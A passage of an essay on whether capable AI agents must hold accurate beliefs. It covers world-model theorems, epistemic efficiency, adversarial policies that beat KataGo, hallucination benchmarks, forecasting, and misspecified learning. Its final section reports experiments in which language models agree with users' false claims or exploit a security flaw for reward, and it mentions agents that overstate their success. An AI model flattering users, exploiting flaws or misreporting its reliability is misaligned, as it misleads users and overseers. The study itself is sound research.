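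An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. It can afford the less likely side of a bet only if that side's probability is at least (1 − d) times the other's. With d = 0.1, the number at which it switches must have at least 47% of the probability at or below it and at least 47% at or above it. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the average, then keeps that number close to the true average of N × P. Each run adds two steps to the goal and the opening action adds one, so n = 2N + 1. The error in the estimate is therefore at most

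√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

### How accurate the model must be

With n = 201, which allows 100 runs, and d = 0, the bound limits the error to 0.05 for a transition of probability 0.5. For a transition of probability 0.01, the limit is about 0.01, which is as large as the probability itself, so the estimate could be 0 and the model may omit the transition altogether.

This weakness matters for rare disasters. If a deployment command has a 0.5% chance of corrupting a database, the most likely result of 100 uses is no corruption, with a probability of about 61%. A perfect agent would therefore make the same bets in these tests as if corruption were impossible. The tests can't distinguish any probability below about 0.7% from zero. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited horizons or some failures need to learn only the more common transitions.

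Longer goals require a more accurate world model, even for agents that usually fail. An agent with d = 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best achievable chance of success. For such an agent, the error bound at P = 0.5 is a loose 0.16 when n = 201, but it is back to 0.05 when n = 2,001. For agents close to perfect, Richens and colleagues derive a tighter bound that shrinks roughly as d/√n + 1/n.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. When the goal depth increased from 10 to 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents with 500 steps. This is probably because the procedure can't recover more than the agent has learned.

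All the agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the worst-case bound useless. The procedure still worked well on average, which suggests the theorem's assumption is stronger than it needs to be. But the researchers built these agents to learn an explicit model of the environment and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether an agent without a built-in model would form one.

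### Why short-sighted agents need no model

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents whose goals all concern the next state. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, and the ranking of actions doesn't determine the probabilities. In the extreme case where all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal whether the chance of reaching the desired state is 1% or 99%, so that chance can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

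A short-sighted agent may still have an accurate model, but its competence doesn't prove that it does. Other pressures can require accuracy even over a single step. For example, next-token prediction rewards accurate probabilities, even though each prediction covers only the next token.

### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases, provided that the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that picks its opening action by tossing a fair coin wins half of its bets, which is at least half of the best achievable rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Below the limit, random choices make the estimates less precise but still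 informative. For 100 runs and P = 0.5, the bound rises from 0.05 to about 0.07 for a perfect agent, and from about 0.06 to 0.12 for an agent with d = 0.4.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The original goal "at most 30 passes in 100 runs" includes a vast number of sequences of passes and failures, each as a separate alternative. His goals have only two alternatives, such as one pass or s failures in a row. If P is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures to one pass, but prefers one pass to four failures. Those choices place P between about 0.28 and 0.32. With longer sequences, the error shrinks roughly like (log n)/n.

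Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that the agent never knows where it is. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually complete all the required runs. It only has to get its opening bet right, and it may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals instead concerned what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less.

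This also makes the original theorem less surprising. The goals in its proof are navigation tasks that amount to bets on how often each transition occurs. An agent that wins such bets about everything in its environment must have information about all of it. The theorem is still useful because it shows exactly how much accuracy a given success rate requires. But an agent could be good at ordinary software work without being good at these bets, and the theorem would then imply nothing about that agent.

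### Good performance on average

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with low regret on average over a specified set of them. He measures regret as a share of the best achievable success rate. Suppose an agent bets on whether an event with probability 0.5 + m or 0.5 − m will occur, and bets on the wrong side with probability w. Its regret is then

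w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the event has a probability of 0.8, then m is 0.3, and an agent that bets wrongly 10% of the time has a regret of 0.075. If the probability is 0.51, an agent that always bets wrongly has a regret of only 0.04. Low average regret therefore shows that an agent is usually right when one outcome is much more likely than the other, but very little about how it does when the probability is close to 0.5.

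From this, Nayebi derives a bound on the average error of a recovered world model, which also holds for agents that choose at random. It is more realistic than a guarantee about every goal, but weaker. In the bound of Richens and colleagues, long enough goals make the error small at any failure rate below 1. Nayebi's bound allows an average error of at least 0.05 when the average regret is 0.05, however long the goals are. An average can also hide large mistakes. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, so an average error of 0.01 is compatible with being completely wrong about 20 of them.

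Nayebi asks what an agent that can't see the whole state must be able to predict about its future observations. He proves that even perfect choices on simple yes-or-no bets don't reveal the agent's probabilities, since it makes the same bet at 60% as at 90%. Varying the stakes solves this problem by letting the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With K lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, and no regret, the average squared error is at most 1/(4K²). The typical error is therefore at most 0.5 with one lottery and 0.05 with ten. This is a precise version of the argument that varied stakes make an agent's estimates accurate.

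### What an agent must remember

An agent that sees only part of its environment has to rely on memory for the rest. Nayebi shows that such an agent incurs regret if it forgets a distinction that changes which bet is best. Suppose the answer is "yes" with 80% probability after one history and "no" with 80% probability after another, and the agent's memory is the same in both cases. However it bets, its average regret over the two cases is at least 0.375.

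In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for an agent that works in several environments without being told which one it is in. If two environments require different actions at a point that looks the same in both, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in each must have different memories when it reaches that point. For instance, an agent whose deployment command sometimes goes to a test server and sometimes to the live one has to remember which server it is using.

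They tested this in ForkWorld, a small maze with a corridor that leads to a fork. In some episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can find out only by trying them. An agent without memory reached the right end 19% of the time, less than the 50% it would have got by always choosing one branch, because it often failed to commit to either. Agents with some form of memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. When these agents first reached the fork, a probe of their internal states couldn't detect whether the controls were swapped. Once they had tried a branch and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time. Its accuracy stayed at 50% for the agent without memory.

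Yamin and colleagues also prove that an observer can reconstruct local transition probabilities from an agent's memory, provided the memory contains enough to predict how well each action would serve a set of extra goals. They choose these goals to test what happens at the next step, so this condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. In ForkWorld, using one agent's memory reduced the error in predicting the next position at the fork from 46% to 17%, so the memory contained some of the information but not all of it.

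Nayebi also shows that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tests, and neither stores any distinction the tests don't require, their memories must match apart from labeling. This gives some formal support to Yudkowsky's claim that very different systems tend toward the same answer to a question about the world. But the result covers only the questions in the tests, and real systems may store many distinctions the tests don't require.

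### What the proofs leave open

The environments in these proofs are simpler than the real world in ways that affect the conclusion. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can always return to any earlier state, but a real coding agent can permanently delete the only copy of a file. The proofs also have the agent try the same action many times under the same probabilities, whereas many important facts about a software project matter at most once.

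Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. Richens and colleagues cover every transition only because their family of goals includes a test of each one. The causal model of Richens and Everitt includes only variables that influence the payoff. A coding agent can be wrong about why a test is unreliable and still do all its tasks well, if none of them depend on the reason. A later section covers which beliefs go untested in practice.

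An agent can know all of an environment's transition probabilities and still not know some of its causal relationships. Suppose that after a bad update, an error message and a crash always appear at the same step. The transition probabilities don't show whether the error caused the crash. An agent doesn't need to know this to pursue goals in that environment, but it does to cope with changes, such as someone fixing the error directly. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

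Nayebi proves that competence also doesn't guarantee knowledge of counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, two commands might each succeed half the time. They could succeed on the same occasions, because both depend on how busy the server is, or on opposite occasions. The transition probabilities are the same either way, so an agent could be perfect at every goal and still not know, after one command fails, whether the other would have worked. Explaining past failures accurately often depends on this knowledge.

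Information that an observer can extract from an agent's choices is not necessarily a belief that the agent uses. An agent that looked up its moves in a huge table listing the right opening action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could work out from its choices that a test passes 30% of the time. But it is hard to point to anything in the agent that represents that 30% and guides it from one task to the next. Real systems could hardly store such a table, since the number of possible goals grows enormously with depth. That makes a compact, reusable model more likely, but this is an argument about efficiency and not part of the proof. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model is encoded in the agent's behavior, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains. The conference version's title, *General agents need world models*, can easily suggest more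 than that.

To show that a system uses its world model, researchers have to look inside the system. Richens and Everitt cite a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's activations. When they altered it, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when the position was unlike any in its training. Such a representation is much closer to a belief in the functional sense, though Othello is a small and fully specified world.

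Richens and colleagues also give a version of their theorem for an agent's own view of the world. If the agent acts almost optimally according to some internal model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. An observer who assumes that the agent succeeds can therefore learn about the environment, while one who assumes only that it acts consistently on its beliefs can learn just those beliefs. A later section discusses training that makes internal models useful instead of accurate.

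None of the proofs concern what an agent says. An agent could act as if a test passes 30% of the time while telling its developer that it passes 90% of the time. The theorems also don't rule out the overconfident coding agents described earlier. They imply that an agent acting on an inflated estimate of its own success will do badly at goals that depend on that estimate, such as deciding when to ask for help. Training will create pressure to correct the error only if it includes such goals. Even then, the agent may keep failing instead of learning the truth, because, as Richens and Everitt point out about causal models, an agent can't learn what its training data don't determine.

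## Whether a superintelligence would make predictable errors

No agent with limited evidence can be right about everything, so people who expect very capable AI systems to hold accurate beliefs need a standard short of perfection. Yudkowsky proposed one called epistemic efficiency. An agent is epistemically efficient in a domain, relative to an observer, if the observer can't predict the direction of its errors there.

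### What efficiency allows

*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses Yudkowsky's example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence might not know the exact number, but nobody should expect its estimate to be 10% too high. The superintelligence could follow any reasoning that led a person to expect this error, and lower its estimate accordingly.

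In symbols, let x be the true value, a the agent's estimate, and I everything the observer knows, including a. The agent is efficient relative to that observer if

E[x − a | I] = 0,

where E is the average the observer expects. The formula doesn't limit the size of the error. An agent whose estimates are always 10% too high fails the test, while one whose estimates are off by 50%, equally often in either direction, can pass it despite being much less accurate.

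Whether an agent's errors are predictable depends on the observer as well as the agent. Consider a coding agent that gives every patch a 27% chance of working, when 27% of its patches do work. A manager who knows only the overall success rate can't improve on that estimate, so the agent is efficient relative to the manager. An engineer who reads the patches and sees that one is broken can improve on the estimate for that patch, so the agent isn't efficient relative to the engineer. If the agent gave every patch a 72% chance instead, it wouldn't be efficient relative to the manager either, because the manager would know the estimate was too high.

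An efficient agent must also be able to consider a wide enough range of hypotheses. If people could consider a hypothesis that the agent couldn't, and it sometimes turned out to be true, they would sometimes predict better. Yudkowsky therefore says an efficient agent must always be able to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as well as any human's.

The idea is mainly useful for rejecting certain stories about AI. In some films, a machine loses because it can't understand why a person would sacrifice themselves for others. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence would lose this way claims to foresee an error that the superintelligence can't foresee itself. Yudkowsky defines a similar property for choices, and says that an ordinary person who sees a modern chess program make a strange move should assume the move is good. He didn't extend this to grandmasters with hours to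 think, because chess programs still made some moves that a strong player could reasonably question.

### The market analogy

Yudkowsky compares an efficient agent to the price of a heavily traded stock. The price can be badly wrong and later fall sharply. But anyone who could reliably predict a 10% rise over the next month would buy now, raising the price until the opportunity was gone. He recommends being as suspicious of a claim to outguess an efficient agent as an economist would be of an uncle who boasts about his profits on General Motors stock.

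The analogy works for short-term prices in busy markets, but not for the companies whose shares are traded. A company's share price often jumps when the company fires its chief executive or drops a policy that investors had long considered a mistake. Investors could see the mistake for years, but it continued because they had no way to profit from correcting it. The share price may have been accurate all along, because it already reflected how badly the company was run.

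This example also shows a gap in the analogy. Outside traders with money remove errors in market prices because they profit from doing so. An AI system that works alone has no outsiders to correct it. It has to find its own errors and have a reason to fix them, and share prices are not evidence that it will.

### A short proof and its premises

One participant in the discussion below Yudkowsky's definition offered a proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. The participant assumed that an AI corrects any bias it knows it has, and that a superintelligence predicts the remaining errors in its own estimates better than people do, since a superintelligence is by definition better than people at such tasks. If a person could predict one of its errors, the superintelligence could predict it too and would already have corrected the bias, so there would be no error left for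 the person to predict.

The proof's weak point is the word "better". An agent might foresee 95 of every 100 flaws in its estimates while people foresee only 5, and those 5 might include one that the agent missed. To rule this out, the proof would have to assume that the agent foresees every error that any person can foresee, which is nearly the same as assuming that the agent is efficient.

Yudkowsky's remark about the star suggests a defense, since a superintelligence could follow any reasoning that a person can. But people may have evidence that the agent lacks. A developer can see which patches crashed after release, or run thousands of copies of an agent and compare their mistakes. The agent could ask for the same evidence, but it would first have to suspect that it was worth having.

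The assumption that an AI corrects every bias it knows of is more plausible, at least when the correction is simple. A coding agent that knows its estimates run 45 points too high can subtract 45. If it knows only that it probably has some bias, it can't correct for it, because it doesn't know which way to adjust. The agent also needs a reason to make the correction, and it has none when the corrected estimate would lead to the same decision, as in the earlier example of shipping patches.

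An agent can use its resources rationally without being efficient relative to everyone, because some errors take too much computation to be worth finding. Suppose a game-playing AI has a flaw that loses it one game in a million, and finding the flaw would take a tenth of the computing power used to train it. The AI would usually do better to spend that computing power on something else. A person who happened to discover the flaw could then predict the AI's error, even though the AI had been sensible not to look for it.

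### Christiano's reply

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the same discussion that he had seen "very few arguments about superintelligence that rest on epistemic efficiency". He takes efficiency relative to people to mean roughly being smarter than them in every way. People usually worry about systems that are smarter in some ways, and he sees no sudden change in the safety problem or the economic value of AI when the last human advantage disappears. He thinks efficiency is sufficient for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none of them.

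Christiano adds that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. In his own work, he is willing to start with a more modest assumption, such as that an AI is efficient relative to an average college graduate. In a reply also recorded on Arbital, Yudkowsky agrees that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than necessary to reach a conclusion. But he considers it an extremely plausible result of enough cognitive power, and a quick reply to anyone who expects a very intelligent AI to reason worse than a human could.

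Christiano seems right that arguments about danger don't need to assume efficiency, since an AI with a few foolish beliefs could still do great harm. Efficiency matters more to someone deciding whether to defer to an AI. If the AI is efficient relative to that person, they should adopt its estimate unchanged, because any adjustment they made would be as likely to make it worse as better. Otherwise, they should look for an adjustment that improves it.

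### Predictable blunders in superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides the clearest evidence that a system can be far better than people at a task and still make errors that people can predict. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches through possible continuations before it moves.

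In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponents had access to the network's evaluation of any position, but not to its weights. The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

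The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and trained a second opponent, which lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. This opponent won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search made KataGo less vulnerable, but the opponent still won 72% of its games against the original KataGo at ten million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many.

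The second opponent was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned its method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. Since KataGo chooses moves by how likely they are to win, it must have badly overestimated its chances in these games. Anyone who knows the method can predict that overestimate before the game starts.

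In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tried three defenses: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the trap, alternating rounds of attack and defense, and replacing its network with a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none held up against new opponents trained to beat the defended program. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the version trained on hand-made examples fell for a new trick in which it needlessly gave away two stones.

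The research group FAR AI describes the alternating rounds in *Beyond the Board* (2024). After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every opponent it had trained against, including the original one. A newly trained opponent still won 42% of games against it, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

These results fit one of the proof's assumptions, since training did correct the errors that it exposed. They count against the other, since KataGo was much better than people at Go but no better at finding its own weaknesses. A general AI would have some advantages. It could read about these attacks, suspect that it had similar flaws and train opponents against itself, whereas KataGo can't reason about its own reliability. But the search would still take compute, and nine rounds weren't enough even in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

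### How often leading models guess

For language models, a simple test is whether they admit that they don't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that tests AI models, consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model may decline to answer. The firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

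Models differ in how often they give a wrong answer when they fail to give the right one. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

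A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The benchmark's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions. Leaving partial answers aside, about 21% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 right and about 5 wrong, an error rate of about 7% among its answers. Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly, but users had more reason to doubt any particular answer from it.

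More knowledgeable models don't reliably guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest guessing rate of these six models, yet only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. Between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of right answers rose by 10 percentage points while the guessing rate rose from 4% to 11%. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that Argon had a guessing rate of 15% and got 50% of answers right, while GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51% and got 63% right. Their overall scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43.

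Some newer models have improved a great deal. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell 38 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra was more capable overall than GPT-6 Astra but guessed more. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon now gives more than ten right answers for every wrong one, on a version of the test that leaves out questions that had become too easy.

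The large differences between equally capable models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them. A later section covers why training can reward guessing. The rates also measure models' answers, which may not match their internal estimates. A user who takes every answer at face value will still be predictably overconfident, and much more so with some models than with others.

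### Forecasting against experts and markets

Forecasting is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because forecasters state probabilities and later find out what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI systems with ten professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 94% of the time.

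The gap was 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, then fell to 1.25 in spring 2026. Four individual professionals still beat every AI system. The AI systems also varied widely in quality, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now considers them close. He cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on its benchmark. He also notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus tournament that August.

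Some AI forecasters also make money in markets. One founder told Scott Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Another said that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) believes them. Steady profits like these would mean that an AI could predict the direction of errors in the prices, so even a market that is efficient relative to nearly all people may not be efficient relative to a better forecaster.

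Parity with experts, however, falls short of efficiency relative to them. Suppose an AI gives an event probability p, an expert gives it q, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error of their average forecast is

((p + q)/2 − y)² = ½(p − y)² + ½(q − y)² − ¼(p − q)².

If the AI and the expert have equal squared errors over many questions, the average of their forecasts has a lower squared error than either forecast alone, unless they always agree. When they typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging lowers the squared error by 0.01. The expert can therefore still predict something about the direction of the AI's errors.

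An expert has nothing to add to the AI's forecasts only if the AI's average squared error is lower than the expert's by at least the average of (p − q)², where p and q are their respective forecasts. That margin is 0.04 if the forecasts differ by 20 percentage points. The Metaculus results show AI forecasters catching up with professionals very quickly, but they don't yet show the margin that efficiency would require.

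### How to tell whether predictable error is shrinking

To test whether a system's errors are predictable, researchers would need to measure how much of its error an outsider can remove. Measuring total error isn't enough, because a system could become more accurate while its remaining errors were still mostly in one direction. For the coding agent that assigns 72% to every patch, subtracting 45 points halves the average squared error, so half of its error is predictable. If the best correction for a later model cut the error only from 0.20 to 0.19, a twentieth of that model's error would be predictable.

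The outsiders would have to choose their corrections before learning the answers, since almost anyone can find a pattern in errors afterward. They should also have similar knowledge and resources each time, because otherwise a change in the result might come from better observers instead of better models.

Flaws like KataGo's appear only when someone looks for them, so ordinary questions would miss them. To measure such flaws, researchers could give attackers the same computing budget against each new generation of a system and record how often the attacks succeed. If stronger systems became harder to exploit even for newly trained attackers, that would be good evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The attacks that persisted after nine rounds of defense are evidence against it, though only for one kind of program.

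The choice of questions matters most for the dispute over capability pressure. Developers can train models on trivia and past events because the answers are known. A fairer test would also include questions that nobody could have scored during training, such as how an experiment that no one has yet run will turn out. If predictable error shrank only on the kinds of questions developers train for, that would support the view that training corrects only the beliefs it tests.

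## The case that training leaves many beliefs untested

An AI system might have beliefs about many things that nobody scores during training. People who think capability pressure corrects only the beliefs it tests can accept that a good coding agent must know a great deal about code, but they deny that its success in training is much evidence that its other beliefs are accurate.

### Why some beliefs get no gradient

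Suppose the coding agent gives a probability b that a patch will break something else within a month. In situation s, it takes action a with probability π(a | s), which may depend on b, and the action earns an average reward of R(s, a). If b rises slightly, the expected reward changes at the rate

Σₐ R(s, a) · ∂π(a | s)/∂b.

Task reward can change b only if this sum isn't zero. If b has no effect on what the agent does, every term is zero. The sum is also zero if b affects only the choice between actions that earn the same reward, because the changes in their probabilities add up to zero.

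For example, the agent might fix a bug quickly by changing a settings file that other programs share, or more slowly without changing that file. The tests run as soon as the agent finishes, and either patch passes them 90% of the time. Within a month, the quick patch breaks another program in 20% of cases. An agent that puts this risk at 1% will choose the quick patch, and one that puts it at 20% may choose the slow one, but both receive an average reward of 0.9. The agent could become very good at passing these tests without its estimate moving closer to 20%. The theorems about world models have the same limit, since they cover only the distinctions that an agent's goals test.

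The belief b can change even without a gradient that targets it, because the weights that encode b are also used for other tasks. Training on those tasks can move b toward the truth or away from it. The argument shows only that the reward for these patches doesn't move b toward the truth, and the dispute is about whether anything else does.

### Four ways to escape a test

Some beliefs never affect a rewarded action. An agent whose tasks all use the same database could be wrong about whether another database would be faster without ever losing reward. The error is harmless until a developer planning a new project asks which database to use.

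Other beliefs can be tested only after training ends, such as beliefs about the damage a patch will do a month later. Developers can record what happened to each patch and train on the results, but each round takes a month. Waiting isn't practical for beliefs about whether a program will still be easy to maintain in ten years. A commenter on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* argues that current AI training needs far more data than people need to learn. AI systems can therefore become superhuman in games, math and coding, where data or feedback is plentiful, while lagging in philosophy and long-term strategy.

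Training can also fail to correct a belief because the raters share the error. Suppose the people who rate an agent's advice all wrongly think that rewriting a program in a newer language makes it more secure. Advice to rewrite will get higher ratings, so the gradient will favor the false answer. The agent might come to believe that answer or just learn to give it, and a later section covers the evidence on which happens. The people giving feedback may also have a stake in the answer. The same post warns that AI developers have an incentive to train away any concerns their models have about AI development.

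Some false beliefs persist because they lead the agent to avoid the actions that would disprove them. An agent that wrongly thinks the payments module is too fragile to edit will work around it every time and never find out that it was sturdy. Reinforcement learning has this weakness because it learns from the actions the system tries. In a common setup, the push toward an action is weak when the system rarely takes it. If editing the module would succeed 90% of the time and working around it 60%, the push toward editing is about 250 times weaker for an agent that edits once in a thousand jobs than for one that edits half the time.

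### How an agent's own data can support a false belief

Economists have studied self-confirming beliefs for decades. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) distinguishes two ways they arise. In a self-confirming equilibrium, an agent is right about the results of what it does but may be wrong about what it never tries, as with the payments module. In the other case, the agent sees plenty of relevant data but misreads it because the truth isn't among the possibilities it considers.

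An agent that considers only false models can't learn the truth, but it can learn which of them fits best. Suppose someone watches a fair coin and considers only four possibilities, that it lands heads 25%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the time. With enough tosses, they will become almost certain of 60%. If they consider only 25% and 75%, which fit equally well, they will swing forever between being almost certain of one and almost certain of the other.

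When the agent also chooses actions, those actions determine what data it gets. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a stable state for this situation. Let σ(x) be how often the agent takes action x, Q(y | x) the true probability of consequence y, and Q_θ(y | x) the probability according to model θ. The agent is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if every action it takes is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs include only models that minimize

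Σₓ σ(x) · E[ log( Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x) ) ],

where E is the average over the true consequences. The sum measures how badly a model fits the data that the agent's own behavior produces. Actions the agent never takes have σ(x) = 0, so the data place no limit on its beliefs about them. This is closely related to the missing gradient. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behavior settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

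Their 2026 review includes an example of overconfidence that fits the coding agent well. Suppose the average quality of the agent's work is (skill + testing) × r, where r is how much each unit of skill or testing adds to quality. The agent's skill is 1, but it is certain that its skill is 2. The true value of r is 1, which the agent has to learn from experience. If t units of testing subtract t²/2 from the net benefit, the best amount of testing equals r, so an agent with accurate beliefs would do 1 unit.

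The overconfident agent gets worse results than its supposed skill would produce, so it concludes that the return must be low. It settles on r = 0.62 and does 0.62 units of testing. It then expects an average quality of (2 + 0.62) × 0.62, or about 1.62, which matches the true average of (1 + 0.62) × 1. Because its prediction is exactly right on average, its experience doesn't contradict its beliefs, even though it is wrong about both its skill and the value of testing. If someone made it do 2 units for a while, the results would be better than it expected. But since it never questions its skill, it would raise its estimate of r, and it would gradually go back to 0.62 units once it could choose for itself.

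Trying more actions doesn't always help. Esponda and Pouzo also describe an instructor who praises students after good performances and criticizes them after bad ones. The performances are independent of each other and of anything the instructor says. A better performance usually follows an unusually bad one, and a worse performance usually follows an unusually good one, because most performances are closer to average. An instructor who doesn't allow for this will conclude that criticism helps and praise does harm. If the instructor criticizes every below-average performance, criticism will seem to raise the next one by 0.8 standard deviations. The instructor then starts criticizing even some good performances, and the results still fit the false belief.

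Behavior can also fail to settle. In another of their examples, a company with a mistaken view of demand keeps switching between two prices because the sales at each price make the other look more profitable.

*Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) extends the idea to problems where an action changes the situation the agent faces next, as in most reinforcement learning. The theory may not describe neural networks in training, because its agents have a fixed set of models. *Which misspecifications persist* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) notes that a purely Bayesian agent can never come to believe a model outside the set it started with. Gradient descent has no such explicit set, and a large network could learn to represent its own skill separately from the value of testing if doing so reduced its loss. The theory fits a deployed model better, because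 the model's weights are fixed and it learns only from its context window.

### An experiment on six language models

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models in *Epistemic Traps*. They argue that flattery, confident falsehoods and deception can be optimal given a mistaken model of the world, and that changing the rewards may not remove these behaviors.

In their account of flattery, a system can agree with a user's mistake or correct it. Users approve of agreement with probability p and of correction with probability q. The system wrongly assumes that these add up to 1, so that the more users like agreement, the less they like correction. If it agrees a fraction f of the time, its best-fitting estimate of how often users approve of agreement is

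f · p + (1 − f)(1 − q),

and it agrees whenever this is above one half.

Suppose users approve of agreement with probability p and of correction with probability q, and the system wrongly assumes that the two rates add up to 100%. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.9, correcting users is clearly better. But a system that always agrees gets 60% approval, infers that correction would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. A system that always corrects gets 90% approval and keeps correcting, so the result depends on where the system starts. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.4, each choice does so badly that the other looks better, and the system alternates between them. Honest correction is the only lasting outcome when q is above 0.5 and p is below it. A system with an accurate model would correct users whenever q was greater than p.

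Xu and colleagues tested this on six models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The user made a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model chose to agree or to correct the user, then received a score of 1 or 0. The researchers told the model to maximize its score and showed it its last ten choices and scores, but didn't change its weights. They ran each of 100 combinations of p and q ten times, with 50 rounds per run.

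The models behaved much as the theory predicts. They almost always corrected the user when q was high and p was low, and almost always agreed when q was low and p was high. When both were high, results varied widely from run to run, and some runs got stuck on agreement. When both were low, the models switched most often.

These results don't show that the models held the mistaken belief that the theory describes. A system that repeated a choice after scoring 1 and switched after scoring 0 would also alternate when both scores were low, even with no view about how the scores were related. A system that found one choice with a good score might also stick with it because it never tried the other. Xu and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by asking the models to predict the score for the choice they hadn't made. The experiment still shows that a model can keep an inferior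 habit when its own choices determine its evidence.

In their second experiment, the researchers had models choose between reporting a security flaw, for a sure 10 points, and exploiting it, for 100 points if undetected and −100 if caught. Exploiting scores higher on average only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. The researchers varied the true chance from 0 to 100% and gave the models one of three prompts. In the first, they told the model that the risk was below 10% and that it should "rarely update this belief, even after failures". In the second, they told it that the risk was above 90%. In the third, they told it to estimate the risk from experience but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%.

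All six models followed the prompts closely. With the optimistic prompt, they exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when they were always caught. With the pessimistic prompt, they almost never did, even when there was no risk. With the last prompt, they exploited it less as the risk rose, but often continued after the risk passed 45%.

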